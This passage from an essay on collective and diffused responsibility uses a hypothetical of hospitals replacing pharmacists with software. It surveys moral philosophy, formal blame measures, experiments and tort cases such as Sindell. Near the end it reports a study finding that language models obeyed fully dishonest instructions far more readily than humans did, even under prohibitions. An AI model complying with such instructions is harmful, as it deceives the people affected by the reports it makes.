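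This calculation does not seem to apply to the torturers, since none of them has any chance of making a noticeable difference. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If we asked the victim after each turn of the switch whether he is in pain, he would say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must therefore change at some step, and at that step he can tell the difference. So some torturer makes things noticeably worse, and each of them risks being that one.

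Nefsky disputed this in a reply published the same year. Many states have no exact boundary, so even if the victim must change his answer at some step, that may not show that his pain began there. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and considers cases where there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful. A region's pharmacy service could be such a case. It can cope with a failure when it has a thousand pharmacists but not when it has none, yet there may be no particular resignation that destroyed it. The closing of the last training course is a much clearer threshold.

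### When a hospital can guess what the others will do

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that every case has a threshold, but denies that averaging gives the chance that a single act will cross it. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Someone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that he has almost no chance of selling exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Averaging would instead give each purchase one chance in 5,000 of causing 5,000 more shirts, which is an expected effect of about one extra shirt.

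Budolfson thinks that real supply chains work much the same way. Shops and wholesalers always have some waste and spare stock, which absorb the effect of one customer's choice. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. The pool of pharmacists has buffers too, such as retired staff who would come back for a month or a college that keeps a course open through two bad years.

The table shows how the result for the hospitals depends on what one hospital believes about the others. The last column gives the 3 units that hospital saves minus the expected harm.

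| Belief about how many others will switch | Chance that exactly 59 will | Expected harm | Expected result for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 99, equally likely | 1% | 10 | −7 |
| Any number from 50 to 69, equally likely | 5% | 50 | −47 |
| 99% sure of 90 or more, with the rest spread evenly over 0 to 89 | 0.011% | 0.11 | +2.89 |
| Certain of 90 or more | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The calculation favours switching once the hospital is more than 73% confident that at least ninety others will switch, assuming it spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the numbers below ninety. Kagan accepts this sort of result. He says that if a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, a consequentialist could not object to her buying the sixty-seventh, leaving aside her influence on other people.

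Norcross, who had used a calculation like Kagan's to argue against eating meat, replied in 2020 that such attacks fail, and that even a significantly different calculation could justify giving up meat. Budolfson's point applies in both directions, because knowledge that makes a hospital less likely to be pivotal in one region makes it more likely to be pivotal in another, as the second row of the table shows. But this doesn't help in a region where every manager can see that nearly everyone is about to switch.

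The post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable (2020)*, on a philosophy blog, defends the verdict in such cases because if everyone else is determined to cause a harm, one person's refusal achieves nothing and the fault lies with the others. It argues that a moral theory has a problem only if people could successfully follow it and together cause harm. The hospital case meets that condition. Suppose each manager wants only what is best for the region, expects the other ninety-nine to switch, and therefore switches. All the predictions come true, and each manager has done the best thing available given what the others did. Yet the region has lost its pharmacists, and there is no bad actor to blame.

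Parfit noticed this difficulty in simpler cases, where two people can each do the best thing given the other's choice and still miss a result that would be better for everyone. He concluded that either person may still have failed in her duty. She should also have asked whether she belonged to a group that could do better, and she had a duty to persuade the group to do so if she could. A manager who expects ninety others to switch may be right that her own pharmacists would save nothing, but she still has to explain why she never phoned the other managers.

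The companies that build the most capable AI models can less easily argue that their own contribution makes no difference, because there are few of them. For example, there might be five developers and a harm that occurs once a certain number of them press ahead. If a developer thinks that any number of its four rivals, from none to all, is equally likely to press ahead, it has a one in five chance of making the decision that determines whether the harm occurs, whatever the threshold is. It would need strong evidence about its rivals to conclude that the chance is close to zero.

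### Doing too much of something, and helping without making a difference

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a different objection to judging acts by their expected effects. In her example, Ms Lavish has a heated pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV every Sunday just for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles or takes the bus, and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's, the calculation must give the same answer for both. Either the chance of harm is too small to matter and Lavish does nothing wrong all year, or it is large enough to matter and Green does wrong by driving to her hike. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible, though she admits that someone already committed to judging every act by its expected effects may not mind.

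She thinks an imperfect obligation is a better approach, meaning a duty not to act in the harmful way too often. Green can then take her drive because her overall emissions are low. A hospital could have a similar duty to keep enough pharmacists over the years, which would let it close one small dispensary without having to prove the closure was harmless. This suits the slow drift Rasmussen described, because the duty covers all the cuts together. Someone would still have to decide how many pharmacists are enough.

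Such an obligation also needs a reason behind it, since the manager can say that keeping "enough" pharmacists makes no difference either. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help even when it makes no difference, as long as it contributes to the result in a way that isn't superfluous. In a paper published the following year, she says an act meets this condition, roughly, if the good result might still fail to happen for lack of such acts at the time it is done. When thirty hospitals have switched, the region might still lose its pharmacists because too few hospitals keep them, so a hospital that keeps them is helping. After the sixtieth switch, it is too late to help in this way. This test doesn't need an exact estimate of anyone's chance of being pivotal, which is useful when nobody has good figures. But some people will find it hard to see how an act can make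 progress towards a result that would have been the same without it.

### Complicity in what a group does

As Nefsky explains the view in Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000), people take part in a collective action when they intend to do their part in a shared project, and each is then accountable for what the group does. She retells his example of two friends on a picnic, one of whom ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but he still owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or a share of the cost.

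This fits the torturers well, but the hospitals have no shared project. Kutz calls such cases unstructured harms, and his examples include much environmental damage, since drivers don't set out to help warm the planet. The classification could therefore depend on whether the hospitals acted under a joint agreement. If they had formed a purchasing group and agreed a plan to close their pharmacy departments across the region, each would be a participant and would have to answer for the result, whether or not its own closure mattered. None would be a participant if each signed its own contract with the same supplier, even for the same reasons. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* raises a similar doubt about shoppers, because it is hard to see a purchase as joining in what a company or its other customers do.

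Nefsky suggests one way to extend the idea, but argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) that it only postpones the problem. Even when people cause a harm separately, they can usually prevent it together, so a hospital that keeps its pharmacists could be doing its part in a joint effort to save the pool. But a manager who believes that her pharmacists are useless to the effort will not see keeping them as "her part" in it. If expressing support is enough to do her part, she can do that and still dismiss them.

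Wieland and van Oeveren tried to avoid this in 2020 by dropping the need for any intention. On their view, people take part in causing a harm if they add to whatever causes it once enough others do the same. Even the eightieth hospital to dismiss pharmacists takes part, because it adds to the number of dismissals. They also counted groups that are merely possible. Nefsky objects that she would then have a moral reason not to walk down her quiet street, because there would be a stampede if the whole city did so at once. She thinks their proposal would work better if it covered only groups that might actually form, but she still doubts that adding to a cause matters morally when the addition is clearly superfluous.

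Kutz's idea still helps explain how someone can owe something without having done wrong, as the friend with the drinks can owe the gardener. A hospital might likewise owe something towards retraining pharmacists, even if nobody can show that it should have refused to switch.

### Innocent acts and shared responsibility for the future

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepted much of the manager's argument in "It's Not My Fault" (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry SUV for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He considered many moral principles and found none that clearly forbids it. Global warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and his drive alone would not cause it.

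Sinnott-Armstrong knew that this reasoning must not excuse too much. Suppose that three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing when a sixth joins in. Her push is not needed either, but he counts it as a cause of the death because she means to harm the passenger and because such an act is unusual. The Sunday driver does not mean to harm anyone, and driving is normal. Likewise, a hospital that replaces staff with software to save money does not mean to harm anyone, and its decision is normal.

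The appeal to what is usual is the weak part of this argument. Dismissing all its pharmacists is unusual for the first hospital to do it but common practice by the fiftieth, so each switch would make the next one easier to excuse. If the danger grows with every switch, later switches should be harder to excuse.

Sinnott-Armstrong still thought that governments have a duty to deal with global warming and that individuals should press them to do so. But Nefsky points out that the no-difference argument also applies to pressure from individuals, since one more signature on a petition rarely changes a government's decision. A hospital is in a better position than a petitioner, because a health ministry that hears from one hospital manager about a closing training course may well look into it.

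Iris Marion Young's social connection model, set out in "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006) and the book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), gives such efforts a central place. The book describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because of a redevelopment. She cannot find another she can afford near her job, and when she finds one further away she cannot pay the deposit. The people she deals with act lawfully and mostly treat her decently. Young calls this structural injustice because many people's ordinary, accepted choices have put Sandy at risk of homelessness.

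Young contrasts her model with what she calls the liability model, which assigns responsibility to the person whose past fault caused the harm and, by singling that person out, tends to clear everyone else. She thinks the liability model is right for crimes and torts. In a structural injustice, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, without being to blame for it. They can meet that responsibility only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and how easily they can organise.

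The hospitals then do not need to settle whose contribution was decisive. All hundred contributed and saved money, and they could easily organise a training course through an existing hospital association. Patients and pharmacists would share the task, because they have the strongest interest in change. Young accepted this consequence, though it may seem hard on people who have already lost their jobs.

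In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum questioned whether responsibility for the future can be separated from blame. If a hospital has a duty to help rebuild the pool and does nothing for ten years, it has failed in that duty, and it seems strange to say that nobody may blame it. The objection is convincing, but it leaves most of the model intact, because a hospital could be blameless for the switch and still deserve blame for what it did afterwards.

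### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued that individual officials remain responsible for what they contributed, unless they have a valid excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that holds people responsible for things they had no part in, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets everyone inside it escape responsibility.

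Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, poor safety design, inadequate testing and exaggerated claims of reliability all contributed, and different people caused each of them. Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. She called for clear standards of care for programmers and stricter liability for producers.

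These remedies help when someone has done wrong and the organisation hides who it was. In the hospitals' case, every contributor is known and none may meet the usual conditions for blame. (Inside a hospital, a board may even reach a decision that none of its members supports.)

Andreas Matthias described another way responsibility might disappear. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), he argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. It would be unjust to blame them for that behavior, and the machine cannot be blamed either.

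The checking software creates no such gap, because it did what everyone expected. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested are a better candidate, since a firm that used one might not have foreseen the high prices. But the gap would close as soon as the firm noticed the prices and left the agent running.

Some philosophers think such gaps rarely occur. Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that our ways of holding people responsible are varied and flexible enough for new technology. Someone who did not intend or control an outcome may still have to explain it, put it right or change their practice. A company that releases a system knowing it is unpredictable has also made a choice about risk, like someone who lets an untrained dog off the lead. This argument is weaker in the hospitals' case, because each hospital's choice may have been reasonable.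 It still supports the claim that hospitals owe an explanation or a repair, but not the claim that any of them is to blame.

John Danaher suggested in 2022 that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. When every option is bad, as when a hospital must choose which patient gets the last bed, the person who decides may feel heavy guilt. Handing the decision to a machine might spare her that guilt, though Danaher recognised that this also has drawbacks. The hospitals' decision was not a choice between only bad options, because they could have kept the pool and most of the savings.

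People can also benefit from claiming that there is a responsibility gap. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) call it "agency laundering" when someone uses a technology to distance themselves from a morally suspect action. A hospital board launders its agency if it says that the cost software recommended the dismissals, when the board chose the software and set it to count only wages. A hospital similarly benefits from believing that everyone else was going to switch, because it can then save 3 units with a clear conscience. This gives it a motive to believe the claim on poor evidence. Anyone judging the hospital should ask what it knew about its neighbours' plans at the time and how hard it tried to find out.

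### What hospitals, suppliers and regulators should do

The table applies these accounts to the threshold version before the pool has collapsed. It assumes that a single company supplies the software.

| Account | Hospital | Software supplier | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit: acts that harm together | Keep pharmacists while enough others might, and try to persuade them | Judge all its sales together | Bring the hospitals together |
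| Kagan: expected effects | Keep pharmacists if the chance of being pivotal is above 0.3% | Stop selling when the next sale would do more harm than good | Limit the number that switch |
| Nefsky: doing too much | Keep enough pharmacists over the years | Avoid promoting complete replacement | Say how many are enough |
| Kutz: complicity | Answer for any joint plan it enters | Answer for any regional plan it helps to carry out | Answer for any programme it sponsors |
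| Sinnott-Armstrong: no individual wrong | Free to switch, but press for a rule | Free to sell, but support a rule | Make the rule |
| Young: social connection | Work with others to keep training going | Contribute in line with its power and profits | Use its power without waiting to find a culprit |

The accounts differ most on the hospital, because only the hospital can plausibly say that it made no difference. A company that supplies all hundred hospitals cannot say this, because it could save the pool by stopping at fifty-nine sales. Competition would weaken this argument, since a company with nine rivals could say that it, like the hospitals, made no difference, because someone else would have made the sale.

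A regulator with the power to limit switching has no such excuse, and under every account in the table, it should act. But in practice one body may license hospitals, another may approve medical software and a third may pay for training. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to monitor the number of pharmacists, so the problem of many hands can recur among the regulators.

Even a regulator with no other powers could publish how many hospitals had switched. Before the collapse, this would leave hospitals unable to plead ignorance, but afterwards it would give the remaining hospitals a good excuse to switch too.

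## Measuring how responsibility divides or disappears in a group

Moral philosophers mostly ask whether a hospital is responsible for the loss of the pharmacists. Some computer scientists and economists have tried to calculate how responsible it is, partly so that AI systems can reason about blame. Their methods produce very different results for the same hundred hospitals.

### Degrees of responsibility

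In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) use a broad test of causation. Roughly, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would have depended on that act after some change in what other people did. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of such changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If the outcome already depended on the act, the degree is 1. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

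Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6 to 5. Each of the six could have reversed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one voter could reverse the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

In the version of the hospital case with a threshold of sixty, if exactly sixty hospitals switch, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all hundred switch, any one hospital would be pivotal only if forty others had kept their pharmacists, so each has a degree of 1/41. DeepMind's test for structural risk depends only on whether *k* is zero, while the degree of responsibility falls gradually as more hospitals switch.

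Each degree shows how close a contributor came to being pivotal, not the contributor's share of a total, so a court could not use the degrees directly to divide a bill. They add up to 6 for the narrow vote, 11/6 for the unanimous one, and 60 or about 2.4 for the hospitals. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that a candidate's only supporter in a 1–0 vote has the same degree as each of the hundred supporters in a 100–99 vote, though the hundred might feel that they share the responsibility.

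The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0. Likewise, the hospitals that switched after the collapse have a degree of 1/41 in a model that only counts switches, but 0 in one that records when the pool collapsed.

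Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game and asked how responsible each player was for the result. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the answers better than a simple test of whether the player was pivotal, and better than the size of the player's error. But players in such a game know the rules and can see who did what, which is rarely true of people involved in a slow social change.

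### Blame and the cost of acting together

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

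Suppose the hospitals all decide at the same time, and one of them thinks any number of the others, from 0 to 99, is equally likely to switch. If it switches, its degree of blame is about 0.043. If it is instead certain that all the others will switch, its degree of blame is 1/41, or about 0.024. Kagan's calculation would give an expected harm of zero in that case, so the two methods differ on whether correctly predicting the others' choices excuses a hospital.

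A hospital that had no idea its decision could affect the pool would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern suggest that it may sometimes be better to judge blame by the beliefs a person should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 based on his own beliefs, but high if he should have read the warnings and checked the patient's blood pressure.

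Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also account for the cost of acting differently. To measure blame, they take how much the act raised the probability of the harm and multiply it by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *c* is the extra cost of the alternative and *N* sets how much costs matter. The larger *N* is, the less a given cost reduces blame. This effect of cost is why we don't blame Bob much for Tom's death if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

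With the same even spread of beliefs, switching raises the chance of collapse by only one percentage point, so the hospital's blameworthiness is at most 0.01. If the hospital is certain that all the others will switch, its blameworthiness is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this kind of result troubling. When everyone in a fishing community correctly expects the others to overfish, each person has almost no blame, but the community as a whole has a degree of blame close to 1.

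Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, propose calculating the group's blame first and then dividing it among the members. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. How much blame the group deserves depends on how easily its members could have coordinated. It deserves little if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have arranged fines for overfishing, even if none of them wanted fines.

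Friedenberg and Halpern divide this blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount by which the group's blame rises when she joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these shares add up to the blame of the whole group.

The table compares the measures when all hundred hospitals have switched and each was certain that the others would.

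| Measure | Each hospital | All hundred added together |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern: responsibility, counting switches only | 1/41 | about 2.4 |
| Chockler and Halpern: blame | 1/41 | about 2.4 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: blameworthiness | 0 | 0 |
| Friedenberg and Halpern: share of the group's blame, if coordination was cheap | about 1/100 | about 1 |

Friedenberg and Halpern's method fits Parfit's idea that a manager should have tried to persuade the others. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that needed four votes. A member who voted against it has a blameworthiness of about 0.073, given her beliefs about the others and the burden of changing her vote. A member with the same beliefs who voted for it still has a blameworthiness of about 0.022, because she could have put pressure on her colleagues. The hospitals could negotiate through their existing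 association, so they would find it hard to claim that coordination was too burdensome.

### A decision that no member supports

Responsibility can also be hard to find inside one organisation. Suppose the three members of a hospital's board agree that they should dismiss the pharmacists only if the software is safe, the savings are large enough, and the hospital could hire pharmacists during a failure. They vote on each condition separately.

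| | Is the software safe? | Are the savings large enough? | Could we hire pharmacists in a failure? | Should we dismiss the pharmacists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members oppose the dismissals, but a majority answers yes to each question meant to settle the matter. The board can either dismiss the pharmacists against every member's wishes or keep them, a decision its own answers don't support. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma.

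In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that we should sometimes hold the organisation itself responsible. They think this is appropriate when it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about its options, and can act on those judgments. A hospital with a working board meets these conditions. If we could hold only the members responsible, each of the three could point out that she opposed the dismissals. People would also have a reason to set up organisations that let them cause harm without anyone being held responsible.

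A similar shortfall can occur when individuals are partly responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which some philosophers consider a possible example. Several people were responsible for the crash and its effects, but their combined responsibility may seem too small for the harm.

List and Pettit's argument does not extend to the hundred hospitals as a group. A board can ask for evidence, reconsider its answers and change its decision, but a market has no procedure for this. The regional result comes from a hundred separate decisions, and nobody has the job of checking whether they make sense together. The hospital association might be an organisation that we could hold responsible if it had the power to set staffing rules for all its members, but not if it only published a newsletter.

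### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that several people bring about but for which none of them is responsible. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

- She can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- Her conduct helped cause the outcome, in the sense that it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce it.
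- She had a reasonable alternative that would have made it less likely that she helped cause the outcome.

For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Both helped cause the failure to meet, but neither had an alternative with a better chance of success, so nobody is responsible.

The hospitals do not obviously fall into such a void. When all hundred have switched, each belongs to many groups of sixty that would have been just enough to destroy the pool, so each helped cause the collapse. Any hospital could have avoided contributing by keeping its pharmacists, even though the pool would still have collapsed. Under these conditions, all hundred are responsible if keeping pharmacists was a reasonable alternative and they knew enough about the danger. For simplicity, Braham and van Hees assume that people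 have the relevant knowledge and that every alternative is reasonable. If a hospital could keep its pharmacists only by going bankrupt, or had no way of knowing about the danger, it might not be responsible, and if none of the hospitals were responsible, there would be a void.

The board members may not escape responsibility either. Each could have made the dismissals less likely by voting no on a question to which she believed the answer was yes. Whether this was a reasonable alternative is debatable, because she would have had to misrepresent her own judgment. Braham and van Hees argued in an earlier draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), that Pettit concluded too quickly that a group could be responsible when none of its members was.

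Their 2018 result concerns a large class of decision procedures in which no single person can force every outcome. Such a procedure can rule out voids only if it sometimes makes people responsible for different features of the same outcome, which they call fragmentation. In their example, a committee hires Ben, a social choice theorist, after the chair breaks a three-way tie. A member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, is partly responsible for hiring someone in that field, but not for hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician, is responsible for hiring a man but not for the choice of field. Investigators who asked only who was responsible for hiring Ben would miss this difference.

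### Procedures that leave only one party responsible

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study the opposite problem, in which more than one party is responsible. Under their stricter test, a party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if at least two parties are responsible for the same outcome.

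Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, the president by signing it or Congress by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure and each can blame the other.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can avoid diffusion only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, earlier steps may determine who makes the final choice, but at some point one party gains the power to choose any possible outcome. With only two parties, one must have this power from the start. The proof assumes that the parties act in turn, that everyone can see all earlier moves, that the procedure ends after a limited number of steps, and that chance plays no part. It does not cover secret ballots or other simultaneous decisions.

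The proof first simplifies the procedure without changing what any party can force, for instance by combining consecutive moves by the same party and merging duplicate branches. Suppose Ann decides whether Bob or Carol will make the final choice, and Bob could choose to close a hospital but Carol could not. If Bob closes it, he is responsible because he could have chosen something else, and Ann is responsible because she could have given the choice to Carol. To avoid making two people responsible, everyone who might make the final choice must have the same options. Naumov and Tao extend this reasoning back through the whole procedure and show that those options must include every possible outcome, which makes whoever has the final choice a dictator at that point.

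The converse of the theorem is false, because some elected dictatorships allow diffusion. Under the US rules, for example, Congress can get any result it wants by passing or rejecting a bill and overriding a veto if necessary, but responsibility for a failed bill can still be diffused.

Suppose the hundred hospitals decide in turn and all of them switch. No hospital could have guaranteed the pool's survival, because sixty others might have switched even if it had not. Nobody is responsible by Naumov and Tao's test, but everyone may be by Braham and van Hees's conditions. To determine whether a hospital could have acted otherwise, Naumov and Tao ask whether it could have prevented the result, while Braham and van Hees ask whether it could have avoided taking part.

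A companion paper by Naumov and Tao, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), studies responsibility gaps, which are outcomes for which nobody is responsible. If the decision is yes or no and everyone can see the earlier moves, elected dictatorships are the only procedures that avoid these gaps. This is no longer true if there is a third option.

A region could therefore make responsibility completely clear by letting one regulator decide how many hospitals may switch. But this would give the regulator a lot of power, and people might reasonably prefer to share the decision and the responsibility for it. The theorem shows that a better procedure will not always let them share the decision while keeping responsibility clear.

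### How people behave when others share the decision

Formal measures cannot show whether people behave worse when they are less likely to be pivotal. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested this with real money and live mice. In the baseline condition, each participant decided alone whether to accept money and have one mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. In the main condition, groups of eight decided at the same time, and eight mice died if at least one member chose to kill.

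Participants chose to kill significantly more often in groups than alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech report that the effect grew when they repeated the experiment, and that one of its main causes was participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome.

The groups may not have reasoned badly in doing this. If a participant thinks that each of the other seven has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the rest, her refusal has a 1 in 128 chance of saving the eight mice. On average, she saves one-sixteenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse when she decides alone. Refusing in the group saves more mice on average than refusing alone only if she thinks each of the others is more than about 74% likely to refuse. Some participants may therefore have made the kind of calculation Kagan recommends, while others may have used the group as an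 excuse.

The experiment also differs from the hospital case because any one of the eight participants could cause the harm by choosing to kill, whereas the pool of pharmacists survives as long as forty-one hospitals keep theirs. But the participants knew exactly what would happen to the mice. Hospitals that are less sure about the consequences might find it even easier to believe that their decisions don't matter.

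People can also distance themselves from a harmful act by delegating it to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using tasks in which people could earn more by lying. In one task, participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers. In another, a game, they could pay less tax by under-reporting their income. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others gave instructions to a machine.

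When people reported their own die rolls, only about 5% were dishonest, according to Scientific American. Others had a machine report for them, and gave it explicit rules, chose data for it to learn from, or told it how far to put profit ahead of honesty. A preprint of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could set a goal or choose training data instead of spelling out what the machine should do, whether they had chosen to delegate or had to.

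Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with large language models that received written instructions. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the human agents to, but the models were far more likely to obey a fully dishonest instruction. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it.

Delegation did not make these participants less pivotal. Someone who tells a machine to put profit first can still prevent the lie by giving a different instruction, so a formula based on pivotality would not reduce her responsibility. But she no longer has to state the lie herself. The pricing agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues were given a similarly general instruction, to maximise profit. A hospital board that tells its planning software to "reduce staff costs" may likewise find it easier to cause dismissals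 than if it had to name the pharmacists to be dismissed.

### Unknown thresholds and changing lists of parties

All of these formulas need a causal model, meaning an account of what would have happened if people had acted differently. In the hospital example, the model is that the pool collapses at exactly sixty switches. If the true threshold were ninety-five and all hundred hospitals switched, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/6, not 1/41. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame can include uncertainty about the threshold, but somebody still has to list the possible models and assign each a probability. For gradual disempowerment, nobody knows which changes would make the loss of influence irreversible, or whether there is a threshold at all.

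They also need a fixed list of parties. If ten companies each own ten of the hospitals and decide for all of them, four other companies would have to hold back before any one company became pivotal, so each company's degree of responsibility is 1/5, although every hospital has done the same thing as before. The list might also include the software supplier, the insurers who rewarded lower costs, and the students who chose other careers. It also shifts over several decades as companies merge, governments change and new AI systems take over some of the decisions.

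The formulas are more useful for parts of the problem that people understand well, such as one profession in one region or a race among five developers. They can also serve as a warning before any harm occurs. Chockler and Halpern point out that a system is fragile if any of its components has a high degree of responsibility for keeping it working. In the threshold version, at least forty-one hospitals must keep their pharmacists for the pool to survive. When seventy still do, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/30 for the pool's survival. This rises to 1/10 when fifty do, and to 1 when only forty-one do. A regulator with a rough estimate of the threshold could act as this number rises, without first deciding whom to blame.

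## How courts and statutes treat harm with many contributors

A patient who sues a hospital over the loss of the pharmacists must usually prove that the hospital caused her injury. Courts first ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test works well for a driver who runs a red light, because the collision would not have happened if he had stopped. It fails in two ways for the hospitals.

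In the threshold version, each of the hundred hospitals can show that the pool would have collapsed even if it had not switched. If instead every switch did equal damage, each hospital caused a small part of the regional loss. But a patient who was harmed while waiting for a pharmacist cannot show that staff from one more hospital would have reached her in time.

Judges have long made an exception for redundant causes, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, lets a jury treat a negligent act as a cause if it was a "substantial factor", even when another force was enough by itself. The third Restatement extends the idea to larger groups. In its example, three people independently and carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls over the edge.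 Any two of them would have been enough, so no one person's force was necessary, but all three count as causes. The hospitals are in the same position, except that the harm takes sixty out of a hundred instead of two out of three. However, a hospital that had good reasons to switch can admit that it was a cause and still deny that it owes anything, because it was not careless like the people who leaned on the car.

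### Hunters, drug makers and a salted lake

Courts have also relaxed the rules of proof when a victim cannot tell which of several wrongdoers hurt him. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers. A pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can", and held each of them liable for all the damage, a rule lawyers call alternative liability. It reasoned that both had been negligent, and that if one could escape liability for lack of proof, the other could too.

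Thirty-two years later, the same court faced a case with about two hundred possible culprits. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed as an adult. By then nobody could find out which company had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority of the Supreme Court of California would not apply the hunters' rule as it stood, because the culprit might well be a company Sindell had not sued. Instead, it used each company's market share as the measure of the chance that the company had made the pills. If Sindell sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 20% of the market would owe $200,000 of a $1 million award. Over many such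 cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

Three of the seven judges dissented. They objected that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury, and that the majority had not said how large a share had to be to count as "substantial".

Sindell had also argued that the companies acted together, because they relied on one another's tests and marketing. The Supreme Court of California held that such imitation is common among producers and doesn't amount to a shared plan. A hospital that switches because its neighbours have done so could make the same defence. The court also refused to hold the whole industry liable for following a common safety standard. A federal court had suggested such liability in 1972 for six makers of blasting caps, which had left some of their safety work to a trade association.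 The hospitals would be more like those six companies if their own association had drawn up the plan to manage without pharmacists.

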